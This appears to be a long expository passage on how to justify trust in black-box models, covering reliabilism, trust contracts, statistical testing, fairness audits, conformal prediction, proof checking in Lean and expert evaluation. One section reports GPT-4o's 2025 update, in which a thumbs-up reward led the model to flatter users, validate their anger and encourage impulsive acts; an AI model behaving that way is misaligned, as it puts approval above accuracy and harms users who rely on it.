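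Philosophers call this the generality problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a man who sees a maple tree outside his window. The process that produced his belief could be called perception, vision, or seeing a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and each may have a different success rate. One proposed solution is to use the broadest class that contains the case and cannot be divided further in a way that affects reliability. The class might then need to specify the light, but not the colour of the man's socks.

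This is reasonable advice for testing models, but there is soon too little data to follow it. The pneumonia study had 4,352 test patients. Ten yes-or-no features would divide them into 1,024 groups, averaging about four patients each. If a model were right about all four patients in a group, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as about 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

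Success rates also change over time. Weather forecasts are more reliable than they were twenty years ago, and a medical model may become less reliable when a hospital changes its equipment or treatments. Sometimes the relevant class is missing from the data. The pneumonia researchers would have found no asthmatics treated at home in their test set, however finely they had divided it.

### Shen's trust contract

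Max Shen of the biotechnology company Genentech proposes, in *Trust in AI*, that people should specify the relevant cases before they ask whether to trust a model. Shen takes the idea of a contract from Jacovi and colleagues and gives it a mathematical form with three parts:

- A data distribution: the kinds of cases the model will meet, and how common each kind is.
- One or more tasks: measurements of the model's behaviour on those cases, such as its error rate or the difference in error rates between groups.
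- A test of success: a rule that takes these measurements and returns 1 if the model has fulfilled the contract and 0 if it has not.

A person's assessment of the model is then a probability:

P(success on the contract | evidence about the model's behaviour)

The probability is subjective, so two people with different evidence can reasonably assign different values. It also applies to only one contract, and a complex use may need many. People should combine these probabilities with the consequences of failure before deciding how much to let the model do without supervision.

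Suppose a clinic wants a model that misses fewer than 5% of the malignant moles among its own patients. It tests the model on 200 malignant moles from these patients, and the model misses four. If the clinic initially considered every miss rate equally likely, the probability that the true rate is below 5% is now about 97%. If it had tested only 20 moles and the model had missed none, the probability would be about 66%, so a perfect score on a small test can justify less trust than an imperfect score on a larger one.

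Shen calls it estimation when people can test a model directly on cases from the contract. When they lack the right data or have not fully specified what they want, they have to infer how the model will behave from other evidence. Shen recommends estimation wherever possible.

All the evidence comes as what Shen calls "behavior certificates", each of which pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about the model's behaviour. Some come from the model's design and training, such as a mathematical argument that a certain kind of network gives the same output whatever the order of its inputs. Others come from running the finished model, as when someone rotates a picture and finds that the model now gets it wrong.

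Shen would grade each certificate from 1 to 5 on correctness (whether its conclusion follows from the evidence), relevance to the contract, and how easily people can understand it. A mathematical proof might score 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 for relevance, while an ordinary validation result might score 4 on all three. Developers of early medical models often tested on one hospital's data and concluded that the model would work in another, a mistake that grading for correctness should catch.

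### Running a model and reading it

Shen distinguishes four levels of access to a model, which together form a ladder.

| Level | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because they do not know the model exists | Someone whose advertisements a hidden model selects |
| 1 | See some inputs and outputs | A researcher using a web service that limits the number of requests |
| 2 | Run the model at will, without seeing how it works | A developer testing a black box |
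| 3 | Run the model at will and understand how it works | A developer testing a readable model |

Shen argues that level 2 is sufficient for assessing trust. A contract is about what a model does, and its tasks are measurements that a computer can make by running the model on data. Someone who can run the model on any data can therefore make every measurement the contract requires, without the understanding of the model's workings that level 3 adds.

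Shen next considers someone who understands a model but cannot run it, and says that this is enough when both the model and the contract are simple. Programmers can trust a short program after reading it, but they test a long one because even a program that looks correct may contain mistakes. Some programs also behave in ways that nobody can determine without running them. Medicine likewise requires trials of drugs that should work in theory. Shen concludes that, for many real problems, interpretability is not sufficient and the ability to run the model is necessary. The paper's subtitle states without this qualification that black-box interaction is necessary.

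The argument that level 2 is sufficient has a gap, because running a model on a description of a patient shows what it predicts but not whether the prediction is right. The pneumonia researchers could run their network on as many asthmatics as they liked, but to judge whether it was safe to send those patients home, they needed to know what would happen to them there, which the network could not show. The number of possible inputs is also a problem. Even 46 findings with only two possible values each would allow about 70 trillion patients. Shen acknowledges that testing can take enormous effort in practice, but the missing outcomes are also a problem in principle.

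Shen does accept that interpretability has benefits, and some of them are helpful in exactly these situations:

- It can require less data, or even none, because someone who understands a model can work out which inputs are likely to cause trouble.
- It can help when the contract is vague. A person may recognise that a model is unfair before they can say which definition of fairness it violates.
- It is especially good at revealing limitations. One image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Anyone who learned this could predict that it would do badly on pictures of chocolate sauce without a spoon.

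People who find that a model relies on a bad reason know that it will fail on some cases, but they can find many good reasons in a model without establishing that it will succeed. Shen therefore regards interpretability as a useful source of certificates, and testing as the main ground for positive trust. Developers should present the certificates in a form that users can understand, because users may not know what to do with a readable model. This position is weaker than the claim that a tested record is always enough, and easier to defend.

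### Why neither instruments nor experts are a good comparison

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, believes that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but not by a track record alone. Developers often find many networks that score equally well on the same test but behave differently in use. In some fields, rare kinds of events are common when taken together, and even a large test set omits many that will occur in use. In either case, developers may have little warning of problems despite a good score.

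Scientists have grounds besides a tested record for trusting their instruments. A mercury thermometer works because heat makes mercury expand, and a Geiger counter works because radiation sets off an electrical charge in a gas. Duede notes that scientists do not need to understand such a process fully. Galileo improved his telescopes when nobody could adequately explain how lenses bend light. But scientists do need good reason to think that a physical process connects the instrument to what it measures, and a neural network's output depends instead on rules it has learned from data. Computer simulations also lack this physical connection, but scientists know the equations and mathematical methods behind them, whereas they do not know the rules a network has learned.

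A trained network is as consistent as mercury, because it is a fixed calculation that gives the same output for the same input. The more important difference is in how smoothly they respond. Mercury expands smoothly, so a thermometer tested at 20 and 30 degrees can safely be assumed to work at 25, but a network's output can change abruptly between similar inputs. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes an experiment in which Brown and colleagues printed a small colourful patch that made image classifiers report a toaster almost regardless of what else was in the picture. Tests on ordinary pictures would not have revealed this weakness.

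The same point applies to London's comparison with aspirin. A drug acts through a physical process that is broadly similar across patients, even if no one knows what the process is. This gives doctors reason to expect the drug to work on new patients. They have less reason to expect the same of a network's learned rules.

Duede also rejects the comparison between networks and experts. A physicist may accept a theorem on the word of a respected mathematician, but only because other mathematicians can check the proof. A network's output comes with no reasons of this kind, or at least none that anyone can evaluate. Methods that estimate how the output would change if the input changed do not supply such reasons, since nobody evaluates an expert's reasoning by guessing how the expert would have answered a different question.

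Duede concludes that reliance on neural networks needs a new kind of justification, and he sees promise in studying networks by observation and experiment, as scientists study nature. He does not say how much such work would have to show before reliance was justified. His arguments are strongest when a model's output is the only evidence for a claim. When scientists can check the output separately, as they did with baricitinib, they have less need to know why the model is reliable.

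### Responsibility and certification

Koskinen objects that reliability is not the same as trust. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, and many philosophers think they must therefore trust these colleagues in a moral sense. A colleague who fakes data betrays that trust, whereas a broken instrument is only a disappointment. When scientists use an instrument they do not understand, they trust its designers, who do. If a neural network is opaque even to its developers, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how it works. Koskinen says Durán and Formanek describe current scientific practice well but do not deal with this problem.

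Her standard seems too strict. If responsibility required a full understanding of how something works, no company could have taken responsibility for aspirin during most of the twentieth century. A developer can be responsible for testing a model honestly, reporting its failures and withdrawing it when necessary. It can also betray the people who rely on it by hiding bad results.

Koskinen's point about value judgements is stronger. Whoever sets up a cancer test has to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer tumours. In a neural network, training may settle some such choices without anyone deciding them. Testing can reveal such a choice if someone thinks to measure it, and a person can then take responsibility for accepting or rejecting it.

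Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but want to revise it. They point out that people form beliefs by interpreting a computer's output, so the computer's reliability is only part of what matters. Their main example is a rescue robot that police might use to explore a suspected bomb laboratory. If the screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced officer may conclude there is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable process for another.

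They also argue that systems should have to be more reliable when the stakes are higher. Someone who remembers that their bank opens on Saturdays can rely on that memory if being wrong would mean a small fine, but should check the hours if it would mean disaster. Philosophers disagree about whether stakes affect what a person knows or only what it is sensible to do, but on either view a hospital should require more evidence than a music service.

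Finally, Schmidt and Blatt say that responsible users need reasons they can give for thinking a system is reliable. Most users cannot assess the tests themselves, so they have to rely on institutions that certify systems to recognised standards. Certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts, the important design choices, the problems its developers expect and how they have addressed them. The robot's radiation map, for example, is designed to detect radiation from solid objects and may mislead in a laboratory where the contamination is not solid. An officer needs training in such limits, and the certifier has to check the training as well as the robot.

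Certification resembles drug approval, and it makes the reliability view much more practical for non-experts. But Schmidt and Blatt offer only a philosophical argument and an example, without evidence that certifiers find the faults that matter. A certifier who uses the same kind of data as the developer could miss the same problems.

Schmidt and Blatt conclude that computational reliabilism needs some transparency, but the transparency they require of every system concerns how people built it. A developer can describe a neural network's data, components and known weaknesses even if nobody can explain its individual outputs. Reliabilists can therefore accept construction models and still use black boxes. However, they think this will not be enough for many sensitive uses, where an explanation may be ethically necessary.

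## Checking a model against data and expert judgement

A hospital or certifier needs evidence that a black-box model works before relying on it. They can run the model on cases with known answers, check each answer directly, or ask subject experts. Each method supports a specific conclusion, and only under certain assumptions.

### Tests on held-out cases

Testers usually start by counting a model's mistakes on held-out cases, which nobody used in building it. If the model makes no mistakes on 3,000 of these cases, its true failure rate may still be above zero, but the test limits how high that rate can plausibly be.

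If the model fails on a proportion p of all cases, its chance of getting one case right is 1 − p, and its chance of getting 3,000 independent cases right is (1 − p)^3000. The tester looks for the value of p that makes this chance only 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.001

A model that failed more often than one time in a thousand would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 cases. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The 95% means that if many testers used this procedure, at most 5% would report a limit that was too low. One failure would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and three failures to about 0.26%.

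When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million cases therefore requires about three million cases without a failure. This is why testing alone rarely supports claims about very rare disasters.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 3,000 cases are X-rays of 300 patients, ten from each, a model that fails on one X-ray because of a patient's unusual anatomy may fail on all ten. In the worst case, the test gives no more information than 300 independent cases would, and the limit rises to 1%.

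It also assumes that the tester reports every test. If 20 models each fail on 0.1% of cases, and each is tested on its own set of 3,000 cases, there is about a 64% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. A developer who publishes only that result will make the model look better than it is. Developers can avoid this by using one set of data to choose a model and then testing it once on fresh data.

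Errors in the answers that testers treat as correct make test scores inaccurate. If 5% of those answers are wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail on 5% of cases, and a model that has learned the same errors will score higher than it should.

Most importantly, the test cases must resemble the cases the model will be used on. If testers have only a few of these, *Trust in AI* suggests training the model on substitute data and saving the real cases for testing. This makes the estimate of the model's performance less precise but keeps it relevant.

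### External validation

For external validation, a developer might train a model on patients admitted through 2023 and test it on patients admitted in 2024. This resembles real use because a deployed model always predicts cases that come after its training data.

A model can become less useful in a new place even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a model flags 90% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. At a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, it flags 180 sick and 80 healthy people out of 1,000, so 69% of its flags are correct. At a general practice where 2% have the disease, it flags 18 sick and 98 healthy people out of 1,000, so only 16% of its flags are correct.

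An external test provides direct evidence only about the place that supplied the data. Support for a claim about hospitals in general depends on the number of hospitals tested as well as the number of patients. If a model works well at ten randomly chosen hospitals, the calculation from the previous section shows that it could still work badly at up to 26% of all hospitals, however many patients each of the ten contributed. In practice, the hospitals are rarely chosen at random, and those that volunteer for such studies probably keep better records than most. A hospital therefore has good reason to test a model on its own recent patients, even if the model has done well elsewhere.

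### Comparing error rates between groups

An auditor looking for discrimination should calculate error rates for each group separately, because a program can do poorly on one group, as the earlier one did on moles on dark skin. The auditor also has to calculate different kinds of error separately, as this invented example of a lender shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
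| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Would repay, but the model refuses them | 80 (10%) | 100 (20%) |
| Would default | 200 | 500 |
| Would default, but the model approves them | 40 (20%) | 20 (4%) |
| Correct decisions | 880 (88%) | 880 (88%) |
| Approved applicants who repay | 720 of 760 (95%) | 400 of 420 (95%) |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, and approved applicants repay at the same rate in both. But among applicants who would repay, those in group B are twice as likely to be rejected as those in group A.

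The lender could adjust the model so that group B had the same two error rates as group A, 10% and 20%. The model would then approve 450 people in group B who would repay and 100 who would default, so only 82% of approved applicants in group B would repay, compared with 95% in group A. When groups repay at different rates, a model that approves any defaulters cannot give the groups the same two error rates and also the same share of approved applicants who repay. *Trust in AI* notes that there are dozens of ways to define fairness and that some contradict each other. An audit can measure these quantities, but people have to decide which of them should be equal.

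Audits also need enough people in each group. In the example, the 10-percentage-point gap in wrongful refusals has a margin of error of about 4 points. With a tenth as many applicants, the margin would be about 13 points, and the auditor could not rule out that the model refuses reliable applicants at the same rate in both groups.

A harder problem is that lenders don't normally find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. This lender would see only the last row of the table, where the groups look the same. To fill in the other rows, the lender could approve a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, and accept the resulting losses.

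The data can also get worse over time. *Trust in AI* describes a feedback loop in which a model that minimises average error serves a minority badly, its members stop using the service, and later training data contain even fewer of them. An auditor who looks only at current users would miss the people who left.

### Conformal prediction

A doctor can't tell from an error rate, even one for a small group, which individual outputs are doubtful. Conformal prediction addresses this by giving a set of possible answers instead of a single answer, and the user chooses how often the set may leave out the correct one. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any black box.

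Suppose a clinic has a model that looks at a photograph of a skin mark and gives a probability to each of three diagnoses: harmless mole, melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), and something else. The clinic is willing to accept a 10% error rate. It proceeds as follows:

1. It collects 99 calibration cases, which are photographs with known diagnoses that nobody used in training.
2. It gives each case a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.7, the score is 0.3. Higher scores mean worse predictions.
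3. It sorts the scores and uses the 90th smallest as a threshold. In general, the position is the number of calibration cases plus one, multiplied by the desired success rate and rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new photograph, it calculates the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were correct, and keeps every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

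If the threshold is 0.85, the clinic keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. For a photograph with probabilities of 0.60 for a harmless mole, 0.30 for melanoma and 0.10 for something else, the set contains the first two, so the doctor knows that the model hasn't ruled out cancer. If the model gives a harmless mole a probability of 0.97, the set contains only that diagnosis.

The guarantee follows from how the new patient's score would rank if the clinic already knew the correct diagnosis and added its score to the other 99. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, it is no higher than the threshold, so the set includes the correct diagnosis.

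This argument holds even if the model is bad. A bad model gives high scores and therefore a high threshold, so its sets often contain all three diagnoses. The sets still include the correct diagnosis at the guaranteed rate, but a set containing all three doesn't help the doctor choose among them.

The guarantee is also an average over patients. If nine in ten of the clinic's patients have light skin, the sets could include the correct diagnosis for 92% of them but for only 72% of patients with dark skin, and the overall rate would still be 90%. The clinic can fix this by calibrating separately for each group, if it has enough cases. The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples too. With only 99 cases, a clinic might easily have a true rate of 85% or 94%. And if the clinic buys a new camera that changes how the photographs look, the new cases no longer come from the same source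 as the calibration cases, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Randomised trials and monitoring

The tests so far score a model's outputs, whereas a randomised trial measures the effect of using them. A hospital could randomly assign some patients to care that uses the model and the rest to ordinary care, and compare the death rates of the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, so a large difference in death rates is probably due to the model.

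The hospital may do better to randomise whole wards instead of individual patients, because a doctor who sees the model's advice for one patient may start treating others differently. Before the trial, the hospital can run the model and record its outputs without showing them to staff. This can expose technical faults without affecting anyone's care.

A trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to 8%, with the usual 5% limit on false positives. It needs even more if it randomises wards rather than individual patients, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. A trial's result applies to the model together with the staff, the training they received and the way they used its advice. A hospital that changes any of these, or installs a new version of the model, can't assume it will get the same benefit.

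After release, an organisation can monitor whether the model's performance changes. Suppose a model normally makes errors on 5% of cases, and staff check a random 200 cases each week. They expect about ten errors and investigate if they find 20 or more. If the error rate stayed at 5%, they would find that many in fewer than one week in 250. If it doubled, they would have a slightly better than even chance of noticing each week, so they would usually find out within a few weeks.

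Checking a model's predictions against the correct answers works only if those answers arrive quickly. A lender may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults. In the meantime, it can monitor the applications, for example for a sudden rise in the number of young applicants, but such a change may be harmless. A model can also become less accurate even when the applications look the same, for instance because a recession makes everyone less likely to repay.

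Monitoring is especially difficult when people act on a model's warnings. If a nurse responds to a correct warning and saves the patient, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. The hospital could learn how many warnings were correct by hiding some of them at random, but this would be hard to justify if staff have good reason to believe the warnings save lives.

### Answers that people can check directly

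Some answers can be checked without testing the system that produced them. If a program factors 8,051 as 83 times 97, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the two numbers. This check works even if the program is a black box or has often been wrong before.

Proofs are the most developed example. Mathematicians can rarely check every result they rely on, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as a way around this "trust bottleneck". Lean, introduced in 2013, is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A fairly small program called the kernel accepts a step in a proof only if the step follows from the rules of logic, the axioms and what it has already accepted.

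On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The article also reports that OpenAI revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

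Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn papers did not. A single error caused all three withdrawals, so this difference is weak evidence of how many errors Lean prevents. The better reason to rely on Lean is that its kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign unless the step happened to be valid anyway.

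A person still has to check that the theorem in the code is the intended one. Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of a short piece of code that seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of 3 or more, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But the statement in the code is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all zero. This mistake is fairly harmless, because Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement. It would be worse to write a true statement that was easier to prove than the intended one, because Lean would accept the proof and readers might not notice the difference.

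Readers could already make a similar mistake with OpenAI's papers. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper and does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code proved all the main results.

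Checking the statement can itself be a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to understand what the code proves. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most difficult definitions carefully.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI system may also change an argument while translating it into Lean. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also show that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. That result concerns all possible texts, so a mathematician can still compare one theorem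 with its translation. If the theorem in the code is the intended one, Lean's check establishes it even if the written proof contains a mistake. But readers who want to learn from the written proof, or build on its methods, can't rely on the Lean check alone.

The checker has to work correctly too. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean accepted an invalid proof in July 2026 because of a programming error that has since been fixed. Users can reduce this risk by running a proof through several independently written checkers, because an invalid proof would have to get past all of them. Lean now includes four additional checkers, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

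The same method works for software. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described how an AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, and proved the new version correct for every possible input, which no number of successful tests could show.

Proof requires a precise statement of what counts as correct. This is easy to write for file compression, where decompressing a file should return the original. Nobody can write such a statement for predicting whether a patient with pneumonia will be safe at home. A lender could prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score in its model, but not that the score is accurate for that applicant.

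Outside mathematics, people can often check part of an answer. If a model marks a fracture on an X-ray, a doctor can look at that spot. If it reports no fracture, the doctor has to examine the whole image to be sure. Direct checking therefore protects better against false alarms than against things the model missed.

### Comparing a model with experts

Where nobody can prove an answer or wait for the outcome, evaluators usually compare the model with experts. In a blind comparison, experts judge answers without knowing which came from the model, so their opinion of AI is less likely to influence them. *InsightPro* (2026), which tests systems that propose research ideas, gave three experts 72 ideas with the systems' names removed. But it did not rewrite the ideas into a common format, so the experts might still have recognised some systems by their style.

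Experts should also score different qualities separately. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI research proposals with human papers in a blind review. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely they were to succeed. With only one overall score, good writing could have made up for weak ideas.

Raw agreement with an expert is hard to interpret, because two people will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

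κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label (*EmbodiSafety*, 2026). If both judges call half of the cases urgent, they would agree on half of the cases by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.7. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

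The correction matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two doctors read the same 100 scans and each finds cancer in five, but only one scan is flagged by both. They agree on 92% of the scans, but chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is only about 0.16.

How well experts agree depends on the task. In *EmbodiSafety*, a test of how AI systems for robots respond to danger, two experts answered specific questions, such as whether a response had identified the source of the risk. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.97 and 1. In *FUSE* (2026), three specialists in chemical and biological safety judged how AI models had handled dangerous requests, and their kappas were 0.71 and 0.68 for the two sets of responses. One specialist was consistently stricter than the others, giving an average score of 51 out of 100 on one set, while the other two gave 62 and 63.

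An automated judge can match the experts' consensus more closely than the experts match each other, because averaging several experts' scores cancels out some of their individual quirks. *FUSE* concludes that this is impossible, which is too strong. The three experts' scores in *InsightPro* had an average pairwise correlation of 0.57. If each score combines a shared judgement with independent noise, a program that reproduced the shared judgement exactly would have a correlation of about 0.89 with the experts' average. Still, when experts disagree a lot, evaluators need many of them to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

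Disagreement is especially large for judgements about research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before discussion, others agreed with a researcher's choice between two proposals only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for choices that researchers made after discussion and with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared these choices with the scores of the other pair, who had not joined the discussion, so the rise can't come from one researcher persuading another.

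The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals selected for having a clear winner, meaning that one researcher was confident about both and rated them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers match the labels on these pairs 77% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.54 given that chance is 50%. The best AI model matched the labels 60% of the time. Some of the researchers' disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Discussion helps with misreading, as Baig and colleagues suggest, but there is less reason to expect it to produce agreement on which technique will work.

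Even perfect agreement would not show that the experts are right. Ten doctors who all learned the same outdated rule will agree with each other, and a model trained on their decisions will agree with them too. Nobody yet knows which of the proposals in *TASTE* would have led to useful results.

### Correcting and overriding a model

Experts can also improve a model by correcting it during training. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Wondimu, Visser and Buche, 2022) reviews methods for doing this. In a typical method, an expert corrects the model's wrong predictions, and the developers retrain the model with the corrected answers. In another, the program refers cases it got badly wrong to an expert, who gives the right answer and a reason for it. An expert can correct an answer without knowing how the model works, but needs some kind of explanation to correct the model's reasons.

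Wondimu and colleagues describe a method that can learn from experts' corrections even if those are right only somewhat more than half the time. Majority voting shows how this is possible. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of giving the right correction, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This assumes that they make their mistakes independently, so asking more people won't help if they all learned the same wrong rule.

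According to a study that Wondimu and colleagues cite, people who give a model feedback may come to trust it less and think it less accurate, even if their feedback has improved it. Their trust is then a poor guide to whether the corrections worked, so developers need to test that separately.

After release, an expert with the right to override a model can reject individual outputs, but this doesn't always reduce errors. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong. If a reviewer reverses 50 of the wrong decisions and 30 of the right ones, the number of errors falls to 80. If the reviewer reverses 70 right ones instead of 30, it rises to 120. Overriding helps only if more than half of the reversals are correct, so an organisation should record them and check how they turned out.

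Reviewers do better if they have information the model lacks. A doctor can examine a patient and notice a symptom that is missing from the record, whereas an official who sees only the model's inputs has less to add. Reviewers also need enough time, and the authority to disagree without being punished. A reviewer with ten seconds per case may be unable to use the right to override in practice.

### When training rewards approval

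Chatbot developers also collect judgements from users, far more than they could from experts. During training, software scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. If the scores depend on whether people liked an answer, the model may learn to please them instead of being accurate.

This happened with GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update released on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, support their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery under control.

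User ratings are still informative, since OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up may mean only that the user enjoyed the answer. Using experts instead would help with errors that an expert can see, but experts can also prefer a confident wrong answer, especially if they have no time to check it.

Futurism reports that expert testers raised concerns about the model's behaviour before the release and that OpenAI went ahead anyway. The testers noticed a problem but did not have the power to stop the update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people later regret, but a user can remain satisfied for years with a false answer they never have reason to check.

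## The view that high-stakes decisions need models people can read

A good test record shows how often a model is right, but a judge or doctor using it may still not know what its outputs depend on. Some researchers therefore think that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She had worked on many problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and wrote that she had yet to find a high-stakes one that required a complete black box.

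### Why explanations must sometimes be wrong

Rudin argues that if people still need a black box, any post hoc explanation of it must be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it. An explanation that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong about one output in ten, and users usually can't tell which. A readable model avoids this problem because the calculation people read is the one that produces the output.

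This argument works against explanations meant to imitate a whole model. A counterfactual explanation of a single loan refusal is a narrower claim, which can be exactly true. Rudin objects to counterfactual explanations because several changes might each reverse the decision, and the lender doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while misdescribing how the model works. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores and concluded that they depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partly reconstructed COMPAS and found that ProPublica had probably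 assumed the wrong relationship between age and the score. With a different relationship, the scores did not necessarily depend on race. Nobody outside the company that developed COMPAS could settle the question, because the formula was secret.

### COMPAS and a three-rule list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether courts need a secret score at all. The team, which included Rudin, wrote a program called CORELS that looks for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

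(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The penalty for each extra rule, λ, was set to 0.005, so a rule is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least half a percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so the program calculates the best score that any longer version of a partial list could reach, and drops the partial list if it has already found a better one. When no partial lists remain, the program has proved that no other list of the permitted rules scores better on the training data than the best one it found.

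They used the records of 6,907 people who received COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The task was to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. A typical list was:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
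4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The researchers split the records into ten parts and tested each list on a part not used to train it. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, was right 66.0% of the time if a medium or high score counts as predicting a new charge. A half-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the two were about equally accurate. Random forests and the other methods they tried did no better.

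Neither result is impressive, since always predicting no new charge would have been right about 54% of the time. The rule lists also had one advantage, because CORELS learned them from Broward County's own records, while COMPAS is a general product. Still, the comparison is good evidence that judges in that county gained no accuracy from the secret score. The random forests are better evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy, because Rudin suspects that COMPAS would itself be readable if its owner published it.

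A short list has practical advantages too. A judge can see that it ignores how serious the current charge is. COMPAS also ignores this, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know that. A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three answers.

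### The Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation for results like this uses the Rashomon set, which contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film that gives four conflicting accounts of a murder. In symbols, the set is

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where F is a family of models, L(f) is the average error of model f, f* is the model in the family with the lowest error, and θ is a small margin. If the best model is wrong on 30% of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 31%.

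Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, explain why a large set probably contains simple models:

1. Assume that every complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning that their predictions differ by no more than some small amount. A shallow decision tree, for example, can often approximate a deep one.
2. If the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains some complex model together with everything that close to it.
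3. The simple model near that complex model is then also in the set, so it is nearly as accurate as the best model.
4. If several such regions fit into the set without overlapping, each contains a different simple model.

The conclusion depends on the first step. If no simple model comes close to the complex ones, even a very large set of models may contain none that people can read.

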